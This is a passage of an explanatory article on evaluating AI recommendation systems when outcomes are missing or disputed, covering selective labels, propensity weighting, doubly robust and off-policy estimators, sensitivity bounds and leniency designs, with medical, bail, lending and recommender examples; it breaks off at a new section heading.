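# How to evaluate AI recommendations when the right answer is unknown or disputed

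## What is missing when a recommendation is judged

AI systems now advise courts, banks, hospitals and welfare offices, and choose what users of online platforms see. Evaluators normally test such a system by comparing its recommendations with the ground truth, meaning the outcome or judgement that shows whether each one was right. For many of these systems, much of the ground truth is missing, and the rest can be misleading.

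For example, in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to predict which patients would receive a stent or a bypass operation, using electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors decide on these procedures only after passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, so the models learned from catheterised patients alone. Given one patient from that group who had a procedure and one who did not, the models scored the one who had it higher 74% to 77% of the time; random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers then ran the models on about 66,000 emergency visits in which nobody had ordered a catheter or a stress test, and checked which patients had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The models scored a patient who had an event higher than one who did not only 38% to 48% of the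 time. Cardiac events are a rough stand-in for a missed diagnosis, but all three models also did worse than chance at predicting deaths.

This happens because of how doctors choose whom to test. Some heart disease does not show up on an ECG. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets a catheter only because something else, such as chest pain or a blood test, worried the doctor, often with good reason. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore become a sign of disease, and a model will learn it as one, even though it remains a sign of health among everyone else. An evaluator who had only the catheterised patients' records would have passed all three models.

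A recommendation system is software that scores, ranks or advises and leaves a person or an automatic rule to act on the result. Some systems advise officials, doctors and lenders. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives medical treatment, loans, college admission and pretrial detention as examples. Others rank posts, videos or search results for users, who then act on the ranking themselves. The difference matters for evaluation because a judge or a loan officer decides about somebody else, who can only respond to, appeal or contest the decision, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The underlying technique matters less, whether it is a regression on a handful of numbers or a large language model. In both cases, the deployer is the organisation that runs the system and holds its records.

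### Three ways to lack a right answer

Many patients whom doctors resuscitate after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they stop, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether he would have woken up. His outcome under continued treatment is counterfactual, meaning that it would have followed from a decision they did not make. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, the outcome was unknowable even with better records, because treatment stopped or another crisis, such as organ failure, intervened.

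Treating those deaths as failed recoveries makes the problem worse, because a model then largely learns when doctors used to give up. Leaving the patients out of the evaluation can hide large differences between models. Two of the models that Shen and colleagues built ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well (0.882 and 0.884, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). For the patients with unknown outcomes, one model's predicted chances of recovery differed from experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by 5. The second model came closer to the experts partly by lowering the predicted chances of nearly everybody, including patients who did recover, so it is not simply the better model.

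In other cases, the outcome is known but people disagree about whether it counts as a success. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who attends every court date but is arrested for theft in the meantime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, note that New York law required judges at bail hearings to consider only flight risk, while most other American jurisdictions also required them to consider the risk of rearrest. The release would therefore count as a success in New York but a failure in most other jurisdictions (and an arrest is only a proxy for a crime). Judges may also care about racial equity, or care more about violent crime than other crime, and no single outcome captures all of these concerns. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good recovery from cardiac arrest. Many studies use a five-point scale from normal functioning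 to brain death and count patients in the middle grade as having poor outcomes. Shen and colleagues count these outcomes as favourable because such patients often keep improving after they leave hospital.

Finally, the answer may exist, under a definition that most people accept, but only in records that the deployer alone can read. The Epic Sepsis Model is widely used software that warns hospitals when patients may have sepsis, a life-threatening condition. A hospital that runs it can count the sepsis patients it missed, but a patient or a hospital considering buying it cannot. Liu and colleagues cite an external check in which the software missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, and they warn that buyers often cannot rely on the performance figures vendors supply. Social media platforms also control the logs of who saw which post, though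 European law has begun to open some of them.

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth involves all of these difficulties. It concerns nH Predict, a program from the company's subsidiary naviHealth. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), the program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company let the program replace physicians' judgement. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group calls the program a "care support tool" and maintains that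 only physicians deny coverage.

Whether it was right to stop paying after 19 days is hard to judge, because nobody can observe how Lokken would have fared without the care his family bought, or how patients who went home would have fared with more of it. The standard is also open to dispute. Medicare, the public insurance scheme behind these plans, pays for a nursing-facility stay only if the patient needs skilled care daily and can, as a practical matter, get it only there. A family's doctor and an insurer's doctor can read the same chart and disagree about whether the patient meets that standard. As for the records, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and why naviHealth built it, but not its data, rules or source code.

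News coverage of the case often includes the claim that the program has a "90% error rate". Potter traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If the 0.2% refers to patients who were denied, only two in every 1,000 appealed and nobody reviewed the other 998 decisions. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Based on these numbers alone, the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

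### Outcomes under decisions that nobody took

Statisticians write D for the decision about a person, which is either 0 or 1. Y(0) is the outcome that would follow decision 0, and Y(1) is the outcome that would follow decision 1. These are the person's potential outcomes, and we can observe only the one that matches the decision made. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies bail hearings, where D = 0 means release without a cash deposit and D = 1 means cash bail. Y is 1 if the person misses a court date or, in separate analyses, commits a new offence. If the judge requires cash bail, we can never observe Y(0).

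The usual name for this difficulty comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). Selective labels are outcomes that appear only for the cases an earlier decision let through. Begg and Greenes had described a medical version, verification bias, in 1983. This error arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, as in the ECG study. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same structure in loans, school admissions and hiring. It adds that a model, once in use, may change the later behaviour and outcomes on which people would judge it.

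Selective labels can bias an evaluation as well as shrink the sample, because past decisions were not random and often depended on information that was never recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) highlights that a judge may see more than the algorithm does. For example, two defendants may look identical on paper, but one alarmed the judge in court and was jailed. The other's good behaviour after release then tells an evaluator little about how the jailed defendant would have behaved. When such hidden reasons bear on both the decision and the outcome, the problem is called unobserved confounding.

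In lending, only Y(0), the outcome if the loan is granted, is in doubt, since an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. Bail is harder because a defendant might offend under either decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that divides defendants into safe ones, who behave well under either decision, preventable ones, who offend only if released, and risky ones, who offend regardless. An evaluation based only on Y(0), here the outcome if the defendant is released, will count cash bail for a risky defendant as correct, even though it did not prevent an offense. Ben-Michael and colleagues accept this limitation because telling the groups apart would require stronger assumptions.

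### Accuracy, better decisions and good results

Even a complete set of outcomes would leave room for confusion, because people may mean different things when they ask whether a recommendation system "works". They may be asking whether its predictions are accurate, which is judged over many cases. A loan with a 2% risk of default is usually a reasonable loan, even if the borrower does default. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, since the outcome also depends on luck.

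Evaluators may instead be asking whether the advice improves decisions, which it can do only if somebody acts on it. In the Wisconsin county that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied, the judge's decision differed from the software's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had. The rate of wrong decisions did not change. Liu and colleagues mention a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a program's suggestions for helping jobseekers.

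Accurate advice can also lead to helping the wrong people. Suppose a school can afford tutors for fifty pupils and uses a risk model to find those likeliest to drop out without help. The model estimates Y(0). The school would prevent more dropouts by choosing the pupils for whom tutoring makes the largest difference, which depends on Y(1) − Y(0), because some pupils at the highest risk may have problems that tutoring can't fix. The school might still decide to put the neediest first, but the model's accuracy is not enough to justify that choice.

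Evidence may also be missing on whether the whole arrangement does any good, given its costs and the alternatives. Liu and colleagues report that an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout found weak or no effects on students. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial of an advising programme built on student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points, but that result reflects the advisers' work as much as the data. The effect of an algorithm is even harder to isolate in criminal justice. New Jersey's pretrial detention fell after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but governments tend to introduce such tools alongside wider reforms.

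### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Accuracy is the narrowest of these questions, but even it can be hard to answer. In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. It approves 400 people in group A, of whom 20 default, and 200 in group B, of whom 40 default. So 60 of the 600 borrowers default, a rate of 10%. The lender refuses the other 400 applicants, so no one knows how they would have repaid.

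Evaluators usually arrange such results in a confusion matrix, a table that compares decisions with outcomes. Here a "positive" is a default, and refusing an applicant counts as predicting a default.

| | Approved (D = 0) | Refused (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, Y(0) = 0 | 540 true negatives | ? false positives |
| Would default, Y(0) = 1 | 60 false negatives | ? true positives |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

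Three common measures come from this table. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here the share of the 400 refused applicants who would have defaulted. Recall is the share of true cases that the lender flagged, here the share of all applicants who would default that it refused. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that the lender flagged, here the share of good borrowers it turned away. All three measures need the right-hand column. The lender's records would be the same whether 100 or 300 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, but with 100, precision is 25%, recall 63% and the false positive rate 36%, while with 300, the figures are 75%, 83% and 16%.

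Observed outcomes also show some people's losses more than others'. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that in lending, bad loans are visible and mostly hurt the lender, while wrongful refusals are invisible and mostly hurt the applicants.

Now a vendor offers the lender a new model. On the same 1,000 applications, it would approve 650 people. Of these, 550 already have loans from the lender, and 44 of them defaulted. The lender refused the other 100. The vendor divides 44 by 550 and advertises a default rate of 8%, compared with the lender's 10%.

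The 8% default rate describes 550 people whom both the model and the lender approved. Both would have had the same 44 defaults among them, so the rate reflects the lender's decisions as much as the model's. A lower default rate also doesn't by itself make a model better. Refusing everyone in group B would lower the rate to 5%, but it would turn away 160 people who repaid.

The model and the lender disagree on only 150 applicants. The model would refuse 50 people whom the lender approved, of whom 16 defaulted and 34 repaid. It would approve the other 100, whom the lender refused. The case for the model depends on these 100 people, but they never had a loan to repay. D'Amour encountered the same problem as a graduate student, when he consulted for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records made it easy to check an AI system where it was stricter than the loan officers, but they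 couldn't be used to check it where it was more lenient. Statisticians can reweight the known cases to stand in for the unknown ones, or calculate the best and worst results that the data allow, but each method either relies on assumptions or gives a less precise answer.

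## Estimating performance from records of past decisions

To estimate whether the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, an evaluator has to assume something about how they differ from the 600 approved ones. The most convenient assumption is that the lender's records contain every reason for its decisions that also bears on repayment. An approved applicant and a refused one with the same recorded features would then be equally likely to default if both were given loans. Statisticians call this assumption selection on observables. It rules out unobserved confounding, and many methods for reusing past decisions start from it.

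### Weighting the known cases

Suppose the lender recorded nothing about its applicants except their group. Under the assumption, it might as well have picked borrowers within each group by lottery. It approved 400 of the 500 people in group A, so each of them had a propensity of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of approval. In group B it approved 200 of 500, a propensity of 0.4. Every borrower in group A therefore stands in for 1/0.8 = 1.25 applicants, and every borrower in group B for 1/0.4 = 2.5. Inverse propensity weighting counts each known outcome that many times. If the lender had approved everybody, the estimated number of defaults would be

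20/0.8 + 40/0.4 = 25 + 100 = 125

or 12.5% of the 1,000 applicants, compared with the 10% observed among borrowers. The observed rate is lower because the lender approved most of the safer group and fewer than half of the riskier one.

In general, write e(x) for the propensity of approval given recorded features x, and n for the number of applicants, including those refused. The estimated default rate is

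(1/n) × Σ Yᵢ / e(Xᵢ), summed over approved applicants.

This estimate is right on average because an applicant with features x enters the sum with probability e(x) and then counts 1/e(x) times, so each applicant's expected weight is 1. The same weights can be used to estimate other quantities, such as the error of a credit score.

These estimates also fill the empty column of the lender's confusion matrix. Of the 125 estimated defaults, 60 actually happened, which leaves an estimated 65 among the 400 refused applicants. The lender's precision is then 16%, its recall 52% and its false positive rate 38%. All these figures depend on the assumption that only group mattered.

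### Tolerating one wrong model

An evaluator could also ignore the propensities and predict the missing outcomes. Borrowers defaulted 5% of the time in group A and 20% in group B. Applying these rates to all 500 applicants in each group gives 25 + 100 = 125 defaults, the same as before. The two methods agree here because the example has only two groups. With dozens of features, the evaluator has to fit a statistical model of the approvals or of the defaults, and either model can be wrong.

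The doubly robust estimator uses both. It starts with a predicted default rate m(x) for every applicant, then uses the weighted errors among the approved applicants to correct the total:

(1/n) × [ Σ m(Xᵢ) over all applicants + Σ (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) over approved applicants ].

Suppose the prediction model wrongly gives everybody a 10% chance of default, for a total of 100 defaults. Among the 400 borrowers in group A, it predicts 40 defaults, but only 20 happened, so the correction is −20/0.8 = −25. Among the 200 borrowers in group B, it predicts 20, but 40 happened, so the correction is +20/0.4 = +50. The corrected total is 100 − 25 + 50 = 125, the same as before. If instead the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, the errors within each group add up to zero, and dividing them by the wrong propensity still gives zero.

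| Estimated defaults per 1,000 | Propensities right (0.8 and 0.4) | Propensities wrong (0.6 for everyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions right (5% and 20%) | 125 | 125 |
| Predictions wrong (10% for everyone) | 125 | 100 |

The estimator's bias depends on the error in one model multiplied by the error in the other, so the bias disappears if either model is right. It also tends to be small when both models are slightly wrong, so researchers can use flexible machine-learning methods for both.

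The method is less safe than its name may suggest, because both models use the same recorded features. If a loan officer rejected applicants because of something he noticed in the interview but never recorded, both models will be wrong, and more data will not fix them.

### Applicants whom nobody would have approved

If there were also a group C whose members the lender always refused, their propensity would be zero. No borrower could represent them, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Weighting therefore needs overlap, also called positivity, which means that every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. A prediction model would still produce a default rate for group C, but only by extrapolating from groups A and B.

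Estimates are also unreliable when overlap nearly fails. If the lender had approved only two people in group B, each would represent 250 applicants, and a single default would add 25 percentage points to the estimated default rate for the whole pool.

An evaluator can look for such groups in the records. Selection on observables is harder to check, because the outcomes that would contradict it are the missing ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) lists it among the assumptions that the available data cannot test.

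They study a harder version of the problem, in which a hospital or lender wants to know how a model will perform on a new population before using it there. The evaluator has selective labels from the old place and no labels from the new one. They weight each recorded outcome by how common that kind of person is in the new place relative to the old, divided by the chance that the outcome appears in the records. If our lender moved to a town where 20% of applicants belonged to group A, each default in that group would count (0.2/0.5)/0.8 = 0.5 times and each default in group B (0.8/0.5)/0.4 = 4 times. The estimate would rise to 20 × 0.5 + 40 × 4 = 170 defaults per 1,000 applicants.

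In experiments with eICU, a database of intensive-care records, Ulichney and Coston's doubly robust version of this estimator tracked a model's true error in the new population better than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. It also assumes that people with the same features have the same risk in both populations. An evaluator can't test that assumption either until outcomes arrive from the new population.

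### Rankings and the items that users never saw

Platforms have missing outcomes for a similar reason, since a user can only click on an item that the system showed. Off-policy evaluation uses logs from one recommendation policy, or rule for choosing what to show, to estimate how another would perform. Companies want this because live trials on users are slow. Joachims, London and colleagues (2021) note in *Recommendations as treatments* that a live trial needs production-ready software, generally runs for days or weeks, and may give users a worse service in the meantime.

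*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows that ignoring the missing outcomes can reverse a comparison. People mostly rate films they like, so low ratings are scarce in the data. The researchers took a complete set of film ratings, revealed about 5% of them in a way that imitated this habit, and tested several flawed sets of predictions. One set gave five stars to some films whose true rating was one star. Its true average error was 0.102 stars, but on the revealed ratings it appeared to be only 0.011. Another set gave five stars to films whose true rating was four. Its true error was 0.026, but it appeared to be 0.173. An evaluator who looked only at the revealed ratings would have chosen the worse predictions. Inverse propensity weighting recovered both true errors.

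Schnabel and colleagues set the propensities themselves, so their weights were exactly right. A platform can come close to this if its software chooses items partly at random and logs the probabilities. When users choose what to watch, or when judges and loan officers make the decisions, an evaluator has to estimate the propensities, and the recorded features limit how accurate those estimates can be.

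For a single recommended item, the weight is the probability that the new policy would show it divided by the probability that the old policy did. Suppose a video service shows a superhero film on 950 of 1,000 visits and a Scandinavian thriller on the other 50. Users click on the superhero film 95 times and on the thriller 10 times. A new policy would show each film half the time. Each superhero click then counts 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 times and each thriller click 0.5/0.05 = 10 times, so the estimated click rate is (50 + 100)/1,000 = 15%. But one more thriller click would raise the estimate by 1 percentage point, while one more superhero click would raise it by only 0.05 points.

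That instability gets much worse in real catalogues. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) points out that recommenders may choose among thousands or millions of items, so most items have tiny or zero propensities. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (Betlei, 2026) measures the effect in the logs of a large shopping recommender. The effective sample size was about 0.003 of the actual number of records, so a million logged recommendations would be as informative as about 3,000 equally weighted ones.

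Evaluators can cap the largest weights, rescale the weights to sum to one, or use a doubly robust estimator. According to Joachims and colleagues, these methods make estimates steadier but usually introduce some bias. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds that controlling the weights is often not enough when the catalogue is very large.

Another approach is to pool similar items. Saito and Joachims weight features of the items, such as genre, instead of the items themselves. If the old policy rarely showed a particular thriller but often showed similar ones, clicks on those can substitute for the missing clicks. Choosing features that capture what users care about is often difficult, so *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) presents a method that learns them from the logs.

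Betlei tested pooling with click rates from KuaiRand, a public dataset that includes items shown to users at random, so the true value of any policy was known. The tested policy had a true click rate of 0.499. Plain inverse propensity weighting typically missed it by 1.57, even though a click rate cannot exceed 1. Rescaling the weights reduced the error to 0.155, and grouping the items as well reduced it to 0.087. The last figure somewhat understates the error to expect in practice, because Betlei used the true value to choose the group size. Choosing the size from the logs alone gave an error of 0.109.

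A company would mainly use such estimates to decide which new systems to test live, and they were still poor for this purpose. When Betlei ranked 16 candidate systems, the correlation with their true order was 0.18 with grouping and 0.15 without, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Grouping also hides differences between systems that only swap items within a group.

On many platforms, the software always shows the same user the same ranking, so there is no randomness to reweight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the old system always lists three items in one order, while the new system would use that order 10% of the time. The usual estimator multiplies the old results by 0.1 and assigns a value of zero to the other 90% of the new system's rankings, so it underestimates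 the new system's performance.

Tanaka and colleagues propose using the randomness in users' behavior. Even if the ranking is fixed, a user may or may not click on the third item, so the weight can be the chance of a click under the new system divided by the chance under the old one. An item with a 48% chance of a click under the new system and 20% under the old gets a weight of 2.4. The resulting estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new system had some chance of a click under the old one, and if what happens after a click, such as a purchase, does not depend on the other items in the list. In their experiments, the method had much less bias than standard ones, but it can't be used for items that the old system never listed.

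### When the records leave out a reason

The electrocardiogram study from the previous section shows what happens when selection on observables fails. Schubert and colleagues also ran a simulation to test whether weighting would have corrected their models. They made 70% of disease cases invisible on the ECG and made doctors' testing decisions depend on both the ECG and a clinical sign that the model was not given. A model trained on the tested patients, without weights, gave an untested patient with the disease a higher score than one without it only 38% of the time. Weights based on the ECG alone left this figure at 38%. Weights based on patients' true chances of being tested, which also depended on the hidden sign, raised it to 64%.

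In a real hospital nobody knows the true chances. The researchers found that changing what the models were trained to detect could help instead. They trained models on patients from a hospital in Chongqing, all of whom had undergone the definitive test, then applied the models to the untested emergency patients. A model trained to detect heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which tends to leave traces on an ECG, scored a patient who later had a major cardiac event above one who did not 71% of the time. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, did so only 31% of the time. The tenth of patients it scored as riskiest had an event rate of 5.7%, while the tenth it scored as safest had a rate of 34.3%. A model trained on a broad category that included both conditions ranked such pairs correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

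So a model could not learn the broad diagnosis, which doctors would probably ask for, from tested patients' ECGs. The narrower target worked because the Chongqing records distinguished between types of heart disease. Few datasets on bail or lending let evaluators narrow the target in a similar way, so they need a method that allows for hidden reasons behind past decisions.

### From one number to a range

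The most cautious method is to assume nothing about the refused applicants. If none of the lender's 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate with everybody approved would have been 60/1,000, or 6%. If all 400 would have defaulted, it would have been 460/1,000, or 46%. These two rates are the worst-case bounds, which economists associate with Charles Manski. More applications would not narrow the bounds, because the lender would refuse 40% of the new applicants too.

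Both extremes are unlikely. A competent lender refuses riskier people than it approves, but the 400 people it refused are unlikely to all default. Suppose that refused applicants would default between one and two times as often as approved applicants in the same group. The 100 refused applicants in group A would then account for 5 to 10 defaults, and the 300 in group B for 60 to 120. Adding the 60 known defaults gives 125 to 190, so the range narrows to between 12.5% and 19%.

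The lower end of the range is the estimate from inverse propensity weighting, which assumes the multiple is exactly one. The width of the range shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. For example, the lender's precision could be anywhere from 16% to 33%, and its recall from 52% to 68%.

The same arithmetic can test the vendor's claim that its new model beats the lender's 10% default rate. The model would approve 650 people, so its default rate would be 10% if 65 of them defaulted, and 44 already have. The claim is therefore true only if fewer than 21 of the 100 newly approved people would default. This threshold of 21 is the breakdown point, which measures how badly an assumption must fail before the conclusion changes.

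Whether 21 is a comfortable margin depends on who the 100 people are. If they all come from group A and default at the same rate as its existing borrowers, we would expect 5 defaults, so their true rate would have to be 4.2 times as high to cancel out the model's advantage. If they all come from group B, we would expect 20 defaults, and a rate only 1.05 times as high would be enough. With 50 from each group, the rate would have to be 1.68 times as high.

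### An Australian bank's loan applications

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turned this reasoning into a general method. For applicants with the same recorded features, they define a confounding function, δ(x), as the default rate that the refused applicants would have had minus the rate among the approved ones. The true rate for applicants with features x is then

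rate among the approved + share refused × δ(x).

The evaluator states the lowest and highest values that δ(x) could plausibly take. In group B of our example, the rate among borrowers is 20% and the lender refused 60% of applicants. If δ is between 0 and 20 percentage points, the true rate among all applicants in the group is between 20% and 32%. Setting δ to zero everywhere is the same as assuming selection on observables, and allowing every possible value gives the worst-case bounds.

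An evaluator can set the limits in several ways. She may cap the ratio between the two default rates, as above. Researchers usually call this cap Γ (gamma). She may instead use a proxy, such as whether refused applicants defaulted on credit cards they already had, or derive limits from differences between strict and lenient decision-makers. Many older methods require her to judge how strongly a hidden factor could have swayed the original decision. Rambachan and colleagues think this is harder to judge when people made the decisions, because their reasons may be unclear.

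An average error depends on the missing outcomes in a simple way, so a doubly robust estimator can provide its bounds. The share of defaulters whom a score catches is harder to bound, because changing a missing outcome can change both the number caught and the total number of defaulters. The researchers compute the bounds on such measures with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows.

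They applied the method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to loans, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Outcomes were missing both for applicants the bank rejected and for those who turned down its terms. An applicant might decline because a rival bank had made a better offer, for instance, and the application would not show this.

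The researchers built an ordinary credit score from the funded loans, then a cautious one that assumed unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features (Γ = 2). The cautious score raises predicted risk most for the kinds of applicants the bank seldom funded, because more of their outcomes are missing. If the bank funded only the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching between the two scores would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

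They also evaluated an ordinary score under different values of Γ. Its prediction error, based on squared gaps between predictions and outcomes, was 0.143 if the unfunded applicants resembled the funded ones, and between 0.138 and 0.182 with Γ = 2. The chance that the score ranks a defaulter as riskier than a repayer was 64% under the same assumption, and between 58% and 71% with Γ = 1.5.

The comparison between income groups is more interesting because it might lead to a complaint of unfairness. If the records contain every relevant reason, the score's error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. As Γ grows, the two ranges widen, and they begin to overlap at Γ = 1.69. Anyone who denies that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants must therefore argue that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded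 ones. A credit officer could discuss whether that is plausible.

The choice of measure mattered even more. When the researchers measured how well the score ranked defaulters above repayers, the groups barely differed to begin with (62% for lower incomes and 60% for higher). Squared error usually rises when defaults are more common, even if a score separates good and bad borrowers equally well, so the gap in squared error may partly reflect different default rates. The method can show how much a disparity depends on missing outcomes, but it can't determine which disparity people should care about.

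### Are the bounds too wide to use?

People often complain that a range such as 6% to 46% gives a manager nothing to act on. Narrowing the range requires assuming a value of Γ. The records do not contain the right value, and a vendor will prefer a small one, so the common complaint that the value is made up is fair. A single estimate has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. An evaluator who reports 12.5% has chosen Γ = 1, usually with no better evidence than she would have for 1.5.

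The first half is often wrong, because a decision rarely requires the whole range. The lender's 6% to 46% covers all 400 refused applicants, but the new model would also refuse 300 of them. Those 300 don't affect the model's default rate, which lies between 44/650 (6.8%) and 144/650 (22%) without any assumptions about the 100 newly approved applicants. If half of those 100 come from each group and Γ is 2, the range narrows to 8.7% to 10.6%. That doesn't settle whether the model beats 10%, but it shows that the model is unlikely to do much worse.

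Some comparisons have the same answer whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a lending rule refuses 100 applicants of one kind and approves 100 of another. Records of past decisions show the outcomes for 90 applicants of each kind. Of these, 80 of the first kind repaid and 80 of the second defaulted. The rule therefore makes at least 160 mistakes, while the opposite rule would approve the same number of people and make at most 40.

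*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops a general version of this comparison. It measures accuracy by the rate of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by how close the groups' approval rates are. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm can improve one of these measures without worsening another. If the data show that an existing algorithm is not on the frontier, the method constructs one alternative that, under every possible set of missing outcomes, is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. Such an alternative could matter in court, because American employment law can forbid even a job-related selection procedure if it harms a protected group and a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. The paper is an October 2026 draft that does not yet include its planned applications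 to real data.

An average can also hide a few very bad results. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives bounds on tail risk, the average loss among, say, the worst 5% of cases. It assumes that the odds of the outcome among hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among similar observed cases. If half of the observed borrowers default and Γ is 2, between a third and two-thirds of similar hidden applicants would default. The bounds are sharp, which means that every value inside them fits the data and the assumption, so a narrower range requires more information or further assumptions. Mansouri also adds a separate margin for sampling error, because sampling error shrinks as the data grow while the ambiguity due to missing outcomes remains.

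Bounds can also show which missing outcomes are worth finding. A hidden outcome matters most when its probability is very uncertain and the model's loss would be large under one answer and small under the other. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayment outcomes by hiding some of the outcomes and then revealing a few. Recovering the most informative 16% or so of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity for a given model and loss threshold, compared with 16% when the same share was recovered at random.

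Collecting missing outcomes works best when they were recorded elsewhere, as when another hospital treated a former patient's heart attack. A lender can't look up whether applicants it refused would have repaid the loan, so it would first have to approve some people it would normally refuse and accept some losses. Until then, its records may support only a wide range of estimates of the AI's performance.

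## Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Courts often collect some of the missing outcomes by accident. In many cities, a bail case goes to whichever judge is on duty, and some judges release far more defendants than others. A lenient judge frees people a strict judge would have jailed, and the court records whether they come back for their hearings. Because defendants get their judge largely by chance, the people the strict judge jailed should be similar to some of those the lenient judge released.

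Economists call studies of this kind leniency designs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, list doctors, patent examiners, child welfare investigators and loan officers among other decision-makers whose strictness varies. Most such studies measure how a decision affects people, for instance whether getting a patent makes a start-up more inventive. Evaluators of algorithms use the random assignment of cases to decision-makers to estimate missing outcomes. Unlike weighting, this method doesn't need records of every reason for a decision. For example, a judge may react to a defendant's manner in court, which the records may not include, but if assignment is random, every judge should see about the same mix of defendants.

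### Contraction, step by step

The simplest version of this comparison is contraction, which *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced. Suppose a lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss a court date. A strict judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 70 defendants, of whom 11 miss a court date. An evaluator wants to know whether fewer defendants would have missed a court date if an algorithm had chosen which 70 to release.

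She starts with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released, because she knows all their outcomes. The algorithm ranks them by risk, and she removes the riskiest until 70 are left. Of the 20 she removes, 10 had failed, which leaves 8 failures among the 70.

| | Released, out of 100 | Failures | Failure rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 70 | 11 | 15.7% |
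| Lenient judge's releases without the algorithm's 20 riskiest | 70 | 8 | 11.4% |

The evaluator does not have to guess how any jailed person would have behaved. She also compares the algorithm and the strict judge at the same release rate, so neither can look better by jailing more people.

A difference of three failures could easily be due to chance, though. With 70 people in each group, the gap between the two failure rates is about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. Each judge would have to hear roughly 700 cases before a gap of this size could be distinguished from chance. The number of cases before the most lenient judge limits the comparison, because the method takes all its outcomes for the algorithm from her cases.

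The evaluator must also assume that the algorithm would jail the 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed. If the algorithm had ranked all 100 defendants, it might have released 4 of those 10 and jailed 4 more of the other 90 instead. If one of the 4 extra people it jailed had failed, its release list would contain 66 people with 7 known failures and 4 people with unknown outcomes. It would then have between 7 and 11 failures, and with 11 it would be no better than the strict judge. So contraction tests an algorithm on a group that a person has already screened. If the lenient judge was good at spotting the few most dangerous defendants, the algorithm's result will partly reflect her skill.

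Rambachan and colleagues make the related criticism that contraction reports a single point from the range of failure rates that the data allow. Lenient judges can also narrow that range. Based on the strict judge's records alone, releasing everyone would lead to between 11 and 41 failures per 100 defendants. Based on the lenient judge's records, it would lead to between 18 and 28, and if defendants are randomly assigned, this range applies to the strict judge's defendants too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives a general version of this result, in which the most lenient decision-maker supplies the best lower bound.

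### Bail in New York City

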